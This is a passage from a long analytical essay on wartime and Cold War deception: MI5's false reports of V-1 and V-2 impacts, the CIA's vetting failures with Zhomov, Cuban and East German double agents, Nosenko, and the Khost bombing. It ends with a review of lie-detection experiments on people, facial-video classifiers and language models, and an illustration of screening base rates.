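The 212 Committee had a milder version of the same incentive. If the Germans sank a troopship after reading a message it had approved, its members would have had to answer for it. They were much less likely to get into trouble over a dull agent. Because officials who clear feed material are blamed for releasing too much, they have reason to release too little, and the case officer has to live with the results.

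### Where the flying bombs fell

In June 1944 the Germans began launching V-1 flying bombs, an early type of cruise missile, at London. In mid-June they asked GARBO to report where the bombs were landing, according to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014).

*Double cross*, a statistical study of rocket attacks on Britain, quotes the British scientist R. V. Jones's account of the dilemma in his memoirs. True reports would help the Germans aim, but false ones might expose the agents if German aircraft photographed the damage. Jones realised that a photograph would show where a bomb fell but not when. The first day's bombs had tended to fall short, around Dulwich in south-east London. He proposed giving the Germans the true locations of bombs that had flown unusually far, with the times of bombs that had fallen short. If the Germans matched the reports to their launches, they would think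 the short bombs had gone too far, and any correction they made would shorten the range. Agents often got times wrong anyway, so a mistake wouldn't look suspicious.

MI5 had guarded against German reconnaissance photographs, but the Germans took none of London between January 1941 and September 1944. MI5 didn't know that some of the bombs carried radio transmitters, whose signals contradicted its agents' reports. The agents escaped exposure because the Germans trusted them more than the transmitters. On a captured German map, someone had written that the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio method.

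The case for making the bombs fall short rested on population density. Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* gives the 1944 population of inner London as 10,373 people per square kilometre north of the Thames and 6,842 south of it. If a bomb north of the river killed three people on average, and deaths were proportional to population density, a bomb south of it would have killed about two. Keeping 100 bombs south of the river would then have spared 300 people to the north and killed about 200 others to the south.

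The deception can be defended for saving 100 lives and criticised for the deaths of 200 people who would otherwise have lived. Forces War Records says the few members of the government who knew about the policy were uneasy about it, including Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary. But MI5 had no neutral option, because accurate reports would have helped the Germans kill people in the centre, and an agent who claimed to have seen no bombs would have had Frutos's problem.

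It is hard to tell whether the deception saved anyone. ChiswickW4's *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?* quotes Masterman as saying it saved many thousands of lives. Evans and Delaney conclude it did not significantly change where the bombs fell, partly because German missile officers said they never changed their aiming points.

That doesn't refute Jones, who wanted the bombs to keep falling short. From late June to the end of August, the average point of impact was still in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge. We would expect this if the agents had dissuaded the Germans from correcting their aim, but also if the Germans had never intended to correct it.

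The bombs' inaccuracy limits how many lives the deception could have saved. Half of them landed more than 12.5 km from the average point of impact, in a roughly circular normal pattern. With the average at Dulwich, about 30% would land further north than Tower Bridge, compared with half if the Germans had corrected their aim to Tower Bridge. For the 2,111 impacts that British analysts plotted that summer, the difference is about 420 bombs. At one extra death per bomb, the deception would have saved around 420 people. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be several times too low to support Masterman's claim.

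MI5 used a similar method against the V-2, a ballistic missile that began hitting Britain in September. The Germans could calculate when each rocket would land, so the agents TATE and ROVER reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Masterman claimed that the average point of impact then moved east by about two miles a week for four weeks in early 1945. Andrew estimated that this saved 1,300 lives, a large number compared with the 2,754 people the rockets killed.

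*Double cross* finds that the agents had no measurable effect on where the rockets landed. Rockets aimed at London fell up to 30 km from the centre of the pattern, and the average point of impact moved just as far in other directions at other times. According to the study, the Germans almost certainly believed the agents, but their rockets were too inaccurate for this to make much difference.

### How the costs add up

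A truthful report of one V-1 impact would have been nearly worthless to the Germans, because even a well-aimed bomb could easily land 10 km from its target. But they could have learned much more by averaging many reports, because random errors cancel out. With the scatter that British analysts measured, the average north–south position would have been uncertain by about 5 km after four reports, 2 km after 25 and 1 km after 100. After 25 reports, the Germans could have been fairly sure that their bombs were falling short. A committee that judges each message separately can therefore give away a secret that no single message contains.

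The Germans could also combine the agents' reports with published news. *'Flying Gas Mains'*, a study of secrecy during the V-2 attacks, says officials had to weigh what the public should know against the risk of helping the launching units improve their aim. The government passed off the first rocket explosions as gas explosions.

Each new agent also gives the controllers another set of statements to keep consistent. X-2 sometimes solved this by having an agent say nothing. In spring 1945 an agent code-named FOREST exaggerated Allied troop movements in southern France to suggest an attack across the Italian border. Paul Jeannin, an agent in Marseille, wasn't well placed to report on troops, so he supported FOREST's story by not contradicting it, without giving the Germans any secrets or telling a lie they could catch.

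An agent's past messages limit what he can say later. ROVER was a Polish sailor who had rejoined his navy by the time the Germans answered him, so a British operator imitated his Morse. When the operator died, his replacement explained the break in transmissions by telling the Germans that a lorry had hit ROVER in the blackout. Later messages had to be consistent with that accident.

Controllers need good records to keep track of such inventions, but the records can also embarrass them. The writer Ben Macintyre, quoted by ChiswickW4, says MI5 destroyed the flying-bomb messages because it feared how people in south London would react. None of TATE's reports on V-2 impacts seem to have survived in British or German files either, so historians can't compare what he told the Germans with where the rockets landed.

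A successful agent is also asked for more than his controllers may be able to supply. Frutos was asked harder questions because his work was good. Zhomov's first material was so generous that the CIA sent him lists of what it wanted next, but after the first few months he never again supplied anything certain to hurt the KGB. When the CIA pressed him, he said he was saving his most sensitive information until it had got him safely out of the Soviet Union, an excuse that could work only until the CIA offered to get him out.

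## Vetting failures: plants accepted and genuine volunteers refused

The CIA ran Zhomov for about three years before trying to get him out of the Soviet Union, and until then it had few good ways to test him. Paul Redmond, who helped decide to take Zhomov on and was later the agency's counterintelligence chief, listed four ways to validate a source in a "denied area", a country so heavily policed that officers can barely meet their agents. A service can ask its own spy inside the opposing service about the source, judge how valuable the source's reports are, check the reports against other sources, and study how the case began.

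By 1987 the CIA had lost much of its ability to check a volunteer with its own agents in Soviet intelligence, because Ames had sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet agents in June 1985, some of them intelligence officers. The KGB could influence the other evidence the CIA used to judge Zhomov. It chose what he delivered and corroborated his information by sending the false volunteers he had predicted. It also chose how the case began, with an offer that came when the CIA most wanted to know how it had lost its agents.

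### How the CIA handled Zhomov

Zhomov also benefited from a CIA rule of thumb, because he had been a KGB officer for ten years. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, reviewed past cases and found none in which the KGB had dangled one of its own staff officers, apparently because it feared that such a man might really defect. Nothing suggests that Gerber meant his finding as a guarantee, but according to Orleans, officers in the CIA's Soviet and East European Division came to assume that the KGB never did this, and FBI agents reached the same view independently.

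A record without exceptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the CIA knew of 30 dangles and none was a staff officer. Even if the KGB used staff officers almost 10% of the time, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of such a record. The count would also omit any staff officer the CIA had wrongly accepted. Ames had served in the division and probably told the KGB about the rule, which would have made a staff officer the best person to send.

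Zhomov set the terms of contact in the note he passed to Jack Downing on the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad in May 1987. Every Friday night Downing was to park outside a restaurant or cinema from a list, leave the car unlocked and go inside. Zhomov would search Downing's briefcase, supposedly for diplomatic mail, leave documents in it and take any specially marked envelope. Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov came only about once a month and never on a predictable date.

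The CIA therefore never questioned him at length. The arrangement also let the KGB decide where Downing, the station chief, would be on Friday nights. It was plausible because even an ordinary meeting with an agent in Moscow could last only about four to seven minutes, and Zhomov knew well how closely the KGB watched Downing.

Gerber, by then head of the division, and his deputy, Redmond, were suspicious of Zhomov from the start. They accepted him because they expected to gain either way. If he was genuine, he would be extremely valuable, and if he was a plant, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. But they would learn this from a plant only if they found out he was one. Zhomov claimed that KGB surveillance had caught the lost agents. If he was honest, the CIA should change its methods in Moscow, but if he was lying, it should look for a traitor at home.

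Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA preferred the surveillance story to the possibility of a traitor. The story may still have delayed Ames's exposure. Investigators didn't begin to focus on him until November 1989, when he was one of several suspects, and he was arrested in 1994.

Counterintelligence officers wanted to send Zhomov questions to test him. Some of the division's leaders resisted, worried that sharp questioning would "make him mad". Some questions did get through, and the officers found his answers "vague or improbable".

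The CIA got its first independent information about Zhomov in November 1989, when Sergey Papushin, a former KGB officer, defected in New Jersey and recognised him in a photograph. Zhomov had said he wanted to leave because his marriage was failing, but Papushin said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. This weakened Zhomov's story but did not disprove it, because an acquaintance can be wrong about a marriage.

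By April 1990, after nearly three years of reports, the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were voting informally after every exchange with him on whether he was genuine. A majority said yes only about half the time.

### The exfiltration offer

The division offered Zhomov the escape he said he wanted. He would travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki, using an American passport that CIA technicians had altered. He agreed, supplied photographs and received the passport through a hiding place in Moscow. He was supposed to leave on 10 July 1990, but by 14 July he hadn't reached Helsinki.

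That night Mike Cline, the new station chief, took the Leningrad train with his wife in case Zhomov tried to explain. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped Cline's wife an angry note, in which the writer complained that the passport was too dangerous to use and said he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines noticed unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the watchers. The division concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

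The offer was a good test because the KGB could let Zhomov do almost anything a real spy would do except leave. If he had reached Helsinki, he could have stayed in the West and told the CIA everything he knew about surveillance in Moscow.

Zhomov's failure to appear did not prove he was a plant, because a genuine spy might also have lost his nerve. If the CIA had thought there was a 50% chance that he was genuine, and that 30% of genuine officers and all plants would back out, his absence should have lowered the chance to 23%. A frightened man could also have written the angry note, and Zhomov's job was to follow the station chief. But someone who had just decided to lie low was unlikely to let the Clines see him so easily.

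His later career removes most of the remaining doubt. He rose to colonel-general in the FSB, which took over the KGB's domestic work, and the Russians would hardly have promoted a man they had caught spying for the CIA. Valentin Klimenko, the officer who said he had run the operation, also described it in a 2018 memoir, though Orleans considers him unreliable on the details.

The test revealed an escape route and an example of the CIA's altered passports to the KGB, so the CIA couldn't use it routinely. It also works only when the controlling service is unwilling to let its man go, because a service that wanted to send a false defector would welcome an offer to bring him out.

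### Which warning signs would fit a genuine spy

Orleans lists several warning signs that the CIA could have taken more seriously, but acknowledges that a genuine source can show some of them too. For example, Zhomov seemed too good to be true because he had exactly the access the CIA wanted, but so would a genuine officer with the same access.

His eagerness and his ready-made plan for contact are ambiguous too. The KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have seen both as signs of a dangle, but a careful man risking execution might well plan the details before making his offer. He would also have good reason to avoid meetings and insist on choosing the dates.

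His vague answers and the fall in the value of his reports are harder to excuse. A frightened spy might deliver less for a while, but he would have more trouble explaining his vagueness about things he dealt with every day.

The most telling sign before the summer of 1990 was that Zhomov never asked when the CIA would bring him to America, although he claimed to be saving his best secrets until he got there. A genuine spy would have lost almost nothing by asking, but a plant had good reason not to, because the CIA might have agreed to bring him out.

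The CIA also caught the KGB making a mistake so clumsy that it exposed two of the false volunteers. The Moscow station seems to have attributed the mistake to the KGB's usual poor work. This was reasonable but didn't fit Zhomov's claim that the KGB's Moscow officers had become brilliant. The mistake was better evidence that his story was wrong than that he was a plant, since a genuine volunteer might also exaggerate his colleagues' skill.

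An analyst who treats every sign as independent will be too confident. If six independent signs were each twice as likely to come from a plant as from a genuine spy, they would multiply the odds that a volunteer was a plant by 64. But several of Zhomov's signs had the same cause, a contact plan that made it hard to question him, control the timing or press him for more. If the six signs amount to only two independent ones, they multiply the odds by four.

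### Cuba and East Germany

Zhomov was one man, and some CIA officers doubted him throughout, but in Cuba the agency seems to have misjudged most of its agents. On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected. Anderson and Van Atta, in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, reported his claim that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been a double agent.

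Cuba then exposed many of these agents itself. From 6 July, Cuban television broadcast films of American diplomats picking up bags in the woods and marking benches. The Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference at which ten Cubans, including a tuna boat captain and a bank official, displayed CIA radios and hollow rocks. One said the CIA had given him a medal.

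Published counts of the false agents differ. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says Cuban television revealed 27 and Aspillaga about four dozen. The news report summarises an article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian who sued the agency in 1996, claiming it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. The report spreads the four dozen over 40 years, which can't be right, because Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected. *Castro's Secrets*, Coffey's (2012) review of a book by the former intelligence analyst Brian Latell, gives "more than four dozen", a figure that rests heavily on interviews with defectors.

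These figures don't show what share of the CIA's Cuban agents was false, because none includes the total number of agents. Aspillaga could know about the double agents Cuba was running, but not about genuine agents Cuba had never found. Only the CIA could compare his names with its own list. According to Anderson and Van Atta's sources, the CIA found enough correct names and dates to believe him about most of its agents.

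A former American counterintelligence official told The Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading the United States. Cuba might have wanted to make the CIA distrust its real agents, but a false defector wouldn't explain the films and the captured radios.

The accounts also disagree about how the agents became doubles. Coffey says Cuba discovered and turned more than four dozen CIA spies and also sent dangles, whereas all ten people at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. If they were telling the truth, the CIA should have detected them at recruitment. If Cuba turned them later, even perfect recruitment checks could not have caught them, and the failure was in asset validation. The ten had an obvious reason to say they had worked for Cuba all along, because it made them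 look like patriots from the beginning.

Some of the CIA's usual assumptions about motives probably made its vetting worse. One defector told Latell that Cuba didn't pay 95% of its agents, many of whom it had recruited very young as supporters of the revolution. When Cuban officers heard that the CIA was interested in someone in another country, they tried to reach him first. A CIA officer could pay such an agent generously without gaining any hold over him.

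The CIA's failure in East Germany may have been even more complete. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either worked for his side from the start or switched to it. In one case, his service identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent him double agents.

Wolf was a boastful opponent and couldn't have known about an agent he had missed, so the American admissions are stronger evidence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said Cuban and East German double agents had duped the agency, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the failure had lasted more than 20 years. Fischer puts the total number of double agents for Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union at nearly 100, but there is no separate count for East Germany.

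Fischer also blames the double agents for the CIA's lack of warning in 1989, when it learned from cable television that the Berlin Wall was opening. That example is weak because a spokesman's mistake at a press conference brought the crowds to the Wall that evening, and even an honest agent in the East German government probably couldn't have predicted it.

### Khost

Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor who had written violent articles for extremist websites, agreed to spy on al-Qaeda for Jordanian intelligence and the CIA. He dismissed his writing as "just a hobby", according to *The Triple Agent* (2011), the CIA journal's review of a book by the journalist Joby Warrick. He later claimed to be treating al-Qaeda's second-in-command. On 30 December 2009 he came to a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan and blew himself up, killing seven CIA officers and contractors, a Jordanian intelligence officer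 and a driver.

Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010) reproduces a message to employees in which Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, described the agency's review. Balawi had real access to extremists, and the CIA had independently verified some of his information, so he looked good by two of Redmond's four tests. But Panetta admitted that the CIA hadn't fully vetted him.

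A Jordanian officer had warned the CIA about Balawi about three weeks earlier. NDTV's *CIA was warned about man who bombed Afghan base, inquiry finds* reports that a CIA officer in Amman dismissed the warning, apparently because he thought the Jordanian was jealous of the colleague who handled Balawi. In PBS's *Real-Life Thriller Explores al-Qaida Triple Agent's CIA Infiltration, Bombing*, Warrick says there was a direct warning of an ambush. But his interviewer says the CIA's man in Amman had "smelled a rat", and the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011) says both Balawi's Jordanian handler and the CIA case officer had expressed doubts. If these accounts refer to the same CIA officer, he may have doubted Balawi while distrusting the man who warned him.

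According to Fox News' *CIA Finds Widespread Security Shortcomings Led to Afghan Attack*, officials weighed the suspicions about Balawi against the intelligence he had already supplied. That was reasonable for deciding whether to believe his next report, but much less so for deciding whether to search him. Even if they were 95% sure he was genuine, there was a 1 in 20 chance that they were admitting an enemy to the base, and a search would have done little harm either way.

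Instead, the CIA relaxed its usual procedures because it considered him reliable. The New York Times' *Officer Failed to Warn C.I.A. Before Attack* (2010) reports that nobody screened him at the perimeter and that a large group gathered to greet him. As in the last round of Sobel's game, his past accuracy was weak evidence of what he would do there.

### When the CIA presumed that volunteers were plants

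Refusing a genuine volunteer is harder to detect than accepting a plant, because turning someone away usually leaves no damage to investigate. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, came to believe in the early 1960s that the KGB was almost all-powerful, had a spy high in the CIA and had sent most of the Soviet volunteers and defectors. *License to Spill*, in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that when Gates was a young analyst, the word from Angleton was to presume that all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union were doubles. Redmond says this attitude paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc.

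Angleton's theory was almost impossible to disprove. If the KGB would sacrifice any secret to establish a plant, then a plant would be as likely as a genuine volunteer to hand over even the most damaging secrets. An officer who began 90% sure that a volunteer was a plant would therefore still be 90% sure after ten years of the volunteer's reports.

Yuri Nosenko suffered most from this suspicion. He was a KGB officer who contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Kennedy's assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never used Oswald. An earlier defector, Anatoly Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and Angleton trusted Golitsyn.

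Nosenko made the suspicion worse by exaggerating his rank and inventing a telegram recalling him to Moscow. In April 1964 the CIA locked him up without trial. It held him in harsh conditions for more than three years, but interrogators never got him to confess. An internal review in 1968 concluded that he was genuine, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant.

His lies were weaker evidence of KGB control than they seemed, because a genuine defector also had reasons to tell them. Claiming a higher rank might get him better treatment, and claiming an urgent recall might hurry the CIA into accepting him. The interrogation was also a poor test, because a genuine defector had nothing to confess, a loyal plant might hold out, and anyone might confess falsely to end the confinement.

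Some experienced people continued to doubt Nosenko. Tennent Bagley, who had handled him in Geneva, argued in a 2007 book that he was a plant. The congressional committee that reinvestigated the assassination was certain that Nosenko had lied about Oswald at some point, but it couldn't decide whether he was a genuine defector. The evidence that he was genuine is stronger, but it doesn't resolve every problem in his story. Golitsyn faced similar accusations because he claimed, without much proof, that Western services were full of Soviet moles.

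In a 1971 review, Gerber examined sources and volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as provocations and concluded that most had probably been genuine. Orleans judges that Gerber was right. The review gained influence after Angleton left and helped persuade the Soviet division to work with volunteers again.

Redmond writes that the CIA then overcorrected. In his account, the reaction against Angleton in the mid-1970s destroyed the agency's counterintelligence, so traitors went unnoticed and cases under enemy control multiplied. He adds that officers refused to believe their own agents might be false, especially when promotions were at stake.

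### What remains of the case for suspicion

If Aspillaga and Wolf were even roughly right, a CIA officer who shared Angleton's presumption and assumed that every agent in Havana or East Berlin was a double would seldom have been wrong. Ames's treachery in 1985 showed that Angleton's fear of a Soviet spy inside the CIA was also reasonable in principle, although it doesn't prove that there was a mole in the 1960s.

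False agents could also do serious harm. In 1995 the CIA admitted that since 1986 it had issued 35 highly classified reports based on information from double agents and another 60 based on information from suspected ones. According to Fischer, false information reached three presidents. The CIA replied that the double agents had also supplied some good intelligence. They probably had, as most well-run double agents do.

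The people Ames betrayed are the best argument against presuming that volunteers are plants. More than a dozen real Soviet agents were working for the United States in 1985, and a service that treated them all as plants would have lost what they knew. The CIA could also recognise some false agents. The first names Ames sold belonged to several KGB dangles that the agency had already identified and was running to learn what the KGB was trying to do. He told himself the sale was harmless, but it showed the KGB which of its dangles had failed.

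The evidence therefore supports strong suspicion in some places and weaker suspicion in others. The estimated chance that a source is a plant should start higher in a small country where the security service watches most foreigners than in a country where the CIA has found many genuine agents. It should also fall when a source does something that the opposing service wouldn't let a plant do, which Angleton's theory didn't allow for.

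Gerber and Redmond's compromise, to accept a doubtful source and watch him, avoids turning away a genuine one. But it can also do harm, including to other people. In 1989 the CIA discarded reports from Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic who had genuinely offered his services, apparently because Zhomov's information about dangles made Fedorenko look like one. Ames was one of the few people at the CIA who argued that the information didn't apply to Fedorenko.

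### Why the mistakes lasted

Both kinds of error came partly from rules that had worked before. The rule about staff officers came from Gerber's effort to correct Angleton, but it later helped a false agent look genuine. Such a rule helps the adversary most once he knows that officers rely on it. Orleans advises remembering that there is a first time for everything.

Ambition made it harder to act on doubts. Orleans calls a case officer's longing for a spectacular success "the hunger", and Panetta blamed an "intense determination to accomplish the mission" for the judgments made before Khost, though he didn't hold any individual or group responsible. In his book, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, Warrick found managers at every level blind to the warnings. Both explanations could be true, since a manager who badly wants a case to succeed may ask fewer questions about it.

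Officers are also least willing to offend a valuable source, so he may face the mildest questioning. Zhomov's handlers had no hold over him and feared that he would stop writing. They could have told him from the beginning that every source answered test questions. A genuine KGB officer would probably have understood, because the KGB was itself distrustful.

The full truth about the Cuban and East German cases came from outside them, through a defector from Cuba and the fall of the East German government. Gerber's review is a partial exception, because he re-examined cases the agency had already judged. But his conclusions had much more influence after Angleton left, so better analysis alone wasn't enough.

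The CIA began developing an Agent Validation System in 1987 and introduced it in 1991 to make testing for hostile control less dependent on the officers who ran each case. After Khost, it created a separate vetting group for high-risk counterterrorism sources. Neither reform guaranteed that anyone would act on doubts about a source. The tainted reports that the CIA admitted to in 1995 spanned eight years from 1986, so they continued after the validation system was introduced.

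## Experiments on telling liars from truthful sources

A walk-in may bring nothing that a service can check at once, so the officer who meets him has to judge him by his manner and his story. People are bad at this in experiments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

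In a typical experiment, about 41 people each judged 16 statements of less than a minute, half of them lies. The judges had no special training, no polygraph, and no chance to check anything. Of the 292 groups that gave verdicts of truth or lie, the best averaged 73% correct and the worst 31%, but most were close to 54%. A verdict of "lying" multiplied the odds that someone was lying by only about 1.2, which is very weak evidence.

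In 20 direct comparisons, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no more accurate than anyone else at detecting them. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals who were unusually good at spotting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest person would have scored by guessing. People who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant.

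People may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting and averted eyes, or because there are few good signs to find. A review of 158 possible signs of lying found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, later concluded that the weakness of the signs was the main problem. If so, teaching officers to watch for better signs would improve their judgment only slightly.

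The face is especially unhelpful. Judges who saw only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and in direct comparisons they did worse than judges who read a transcript. People also believed 65% of statements when they took part in the conversation, compared with about 56% when they watched someone else's. That is a reason to have someone other than the case officer assess an agent, though direct comparisons found no significant difference in accuracy between participants and observers.

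### Asking better questions

Most of these judges couldn't question the person they were judging. An interviewer can choose questions that are harder for a liar to answer than for an honest person.

An officer can, for example, hold back evidence. Suppose his service knows that its agent visited a certain hotel on Tuesday. If the officer mentions the hotel first, a controlled agent can invent an innocent reason for going there. If the officer first asks him to describe his whole day, the agent has to decide whether to mention the hotel without knowing what the officer knows. A genuine agent might also leave it out, because he forgot it or was meeting a lover. If, to use invented figures, 60% of controlled agents and 20% of genuine ones would leave it out, the omission would triple the odds that the agent is controlled. The method helps because the officer can compare the answer with a fact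 he learned elsewhere.

Decrypted messages gave MI5 this advantage over Eddie Chapman, but the CIA had almost nothing similar to use on Zhomov until Papushin defected.

An officer can also ask about things a liar is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as the layout of an office, though an honest source may not remember such details. The evidence that such questions help is indirect. Bond and DePaulo found 24 comparisons between people who had time to prepare their statements and people who didn't. Judges were better at telling lies from truths when the statements were unprepared, but the difference was only 0.14 standard deviations, and even 0.2 counts as small in social psychology.

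Another method is to ask for details that somebody could check. Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe the theory behind it, the verifiability approach, in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. Honest people want to clear themselves, so they mention witnesses, receipts and places. Liars want to be believed but fear getting caught, so they offer details that nobody can confirm. The interviewer counts the checkable details but doesn't necessarily check them.

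Counting checkable details would be a poor test of a double agent. MI5's agents or their substitutes visited some of the places they reported on, so their reports could contain as many checkable details as an honest spy's. Even checking the details would have made the agents look genuine, unless the Germans picked one that MI5 had made up.

Claims for better interviewing methods also need larger experiments than many researchers run. In one common design, 50 interviewers each question one person and give one verdict. If a method's real accuracy is 60%, the result could easily fall anywhere between 46% and 74%. If researchers ran twenty such experiments, the highest result would typically be about 73%. Bond and DePaulo found that the results of small studies in their data were widely scattered, while those of large ones were close to the average. They thought luck was the most likely explanation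 for the occasional report of 70%. However, they had excluded studies in which the judges received training, so their results don't show that better questions are useless.

### Machines that watch faces

The most impressive figure for machine lie detection comes from facial video. In *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*, Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured facial muscle movements, gaze direction, head position and "micro-expressions", which are fleeting, involuntary movements. Their program correctly classified 98.07% of clips from real trials and 98.23% of clips from MU3D, a laboratory collection. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, cites the 98% figure when discussing how AI could help validate agents, but describes it as a laboratory result and expects the program to do worse in the field.

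The trial clips come from outside the laboratory, but there are only 121 of them, showing fewer than 60 people. As *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) points out, many of these people either lie in all their clips or tell the truth in all of them. A program trained on one clip of a lying defendant can therefore classify his other clips correctly just by recognising him. Researchers can prevent this by testing the program only on people who are not in its training clips.

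The labels may also be wrong. According to *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021), they rest on police testimony and information from the trials. If a court wrongly disbelieved an honest witness, a program would have to repeat the mistake to get a perfect score.

The choice of measurements can also inflate a program's test score. Yuan and colleagues chose theirs partly with the Fisher score, which ranks measurements by how well they separate known liars from known truth-tellers. This is sound if the ranking uses only the training clips. If it also uses the test clips, the measurements are chosen partly to fit the answers the program is then tested on.

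Such programs do much worse when researchers train them on one collection of videos and test them on another. In *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), most such tests gave poor results, and some were worse than guessing. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs averaged about 52–60% when tested on an unfamiliar collection. On MU3D, where Yuan and colleagues reported 98%, the best reached 57%.

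Huang and colleagues also assembled 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two impostors and one genuine person all claim the same job. Pretending to have a job is closer to a spy's cover than most laboratory lies are. But the clips last less than four seconds on average, and a program that always answered "lying" would be right 67% of the time.

### Machines that judge words

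Programs do somewhat better with words. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 3,653 trained models averaged 74.4% accuracy. But a model trained to detect false hotel reviews may be little help in detecting a spy. Pfründer and colleagues also found that people and language models could often reword a lie so that a trained model classified it as true.

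A general-purpose language model needs no special training, so it would be easier to use on a new kind of source. Markowitz and Levine gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements came from five collections, which included denials of cheating, opinions about friends, court testimony and hotel reviews. For each of seven theories of deception, each model judged every statement twice, once with passages from the literature on that theory and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

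The models were right 54.6% of the time without the passages and 54.5% with them, about the same as people. Without the passages, they judged 59.7% of statements to be true. If half the statements were lies, the models recognised about 64% of the truths and 45% of the lies.

The choice of theory made little difference to the models' accuracy but a large difference to how often they accepted statements as true. With passages on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and believe one another, they accepted 88.1% of statements. With passages on the verifiability approach, they accepted 32.2%. At roughly the same overall accuracy, the first set of judgments would catch about 16% of lies and the second about 72%, but the second would also reject nearly two-thirds of true statements. A service that switched to the verifiability passages would catch more double agents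 and might think its test had improved, when the models were just rejecting more statements, both true and false.

Earlier experiments that Markowitz and Levine reviewed show that models' judgments depend heavily on the setting. GPT-4o was right almost 80% of the time about court testimony but only slightly better than chance about hotel reviews and statements about friends. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, tended to believe people who described their friends and to disbelieve people questioned about cheating. Telling it to act as an FBI agent did not meaningfully change its accuracy. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were old by 2026, and stronger models may do better.

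Asking a model to reason before answering doesn't reliably help it detect lies. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), language models given simple instructions called too many statements true and generally did worse than models trained for the task. When asked to reason step by step, some of the smaller models called too many statements lies instead, while the larger ones still called too many true.

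### How a double agent's lies differ

Most of these experiments test whether a short statement can be recognized as a lie, but a double agent's only lie may be failing to mention a second channel to the adversary. If his own service has deceived him, he may believe the false part of his story.

*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) comes closest to this situation because it studied accounts in which people embedded lies in mostly true stories. The best model reached 64% accuracy, and only after training on such accounts. A ready-made model for detecting deception recognised 76% of the truthful accounts but only 35% of the deceptive ones. However, ordinary people wrote these accounts without help from an intelligence service.

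A double agent can rehearse for weeks, and his controllers can give him true material and genuine-looking papers. Mulligan notes that fabricators used to struggle to produce convincing photographs and documents without an intelligence agency behind them. Good documents could therefore indicate a double agent as well as an honest source. Now that anyone can make them with AI, they are weaker evidence of who is behind a source.

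Signs of fear are ambiguous too. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a reason to want to be believed looked less honest on video than people without one, whether or not they were lying. A genuine volunteer who could be shot if caught has a very strong reason to want to be believed. The CIA's guide described the typical willing double agent as calm in danger, so an officer who distrusts nervous people may turn away the genuine volunteer and keep the double agent.

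However, the experiments leave out some advantages that officers can have, such as knowing an agent for years. Judges who had seen someone before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who hadn't. But familiarity also seems to make people more trusting, and a gain of four percentage points would not have settled the argument about Zhomov.

### Screening ten thousand volunteers

Even a much better test can flag mostly genuine volunteers when few of the people it screens are controlled. Suppose 10,000 people volunteer to help a service, and an adversary controls 100 of them. A test that catches 80% of the controlled volunteers and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 80 controlled volunteers and 990 genuine ones, so only about 7.5% of the people it flags would be controlled. It would pass the other 8,930 people, including 20 whom the adversary controls.

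The table shows what the same test does when controlled volunteers are rarer or more common.

| Controlled among 10,000 | People flagged | Controlled among those flagged | People passed | Controlled among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,007 | 8 (0.8%) | 8,993 | 2 (0.02%) |
| 100 | 1,070 | 80 (7.5%) | 8,930 | 20 (0.2%) |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 800 (47%) | 8,300 | 200 (2.4%) |
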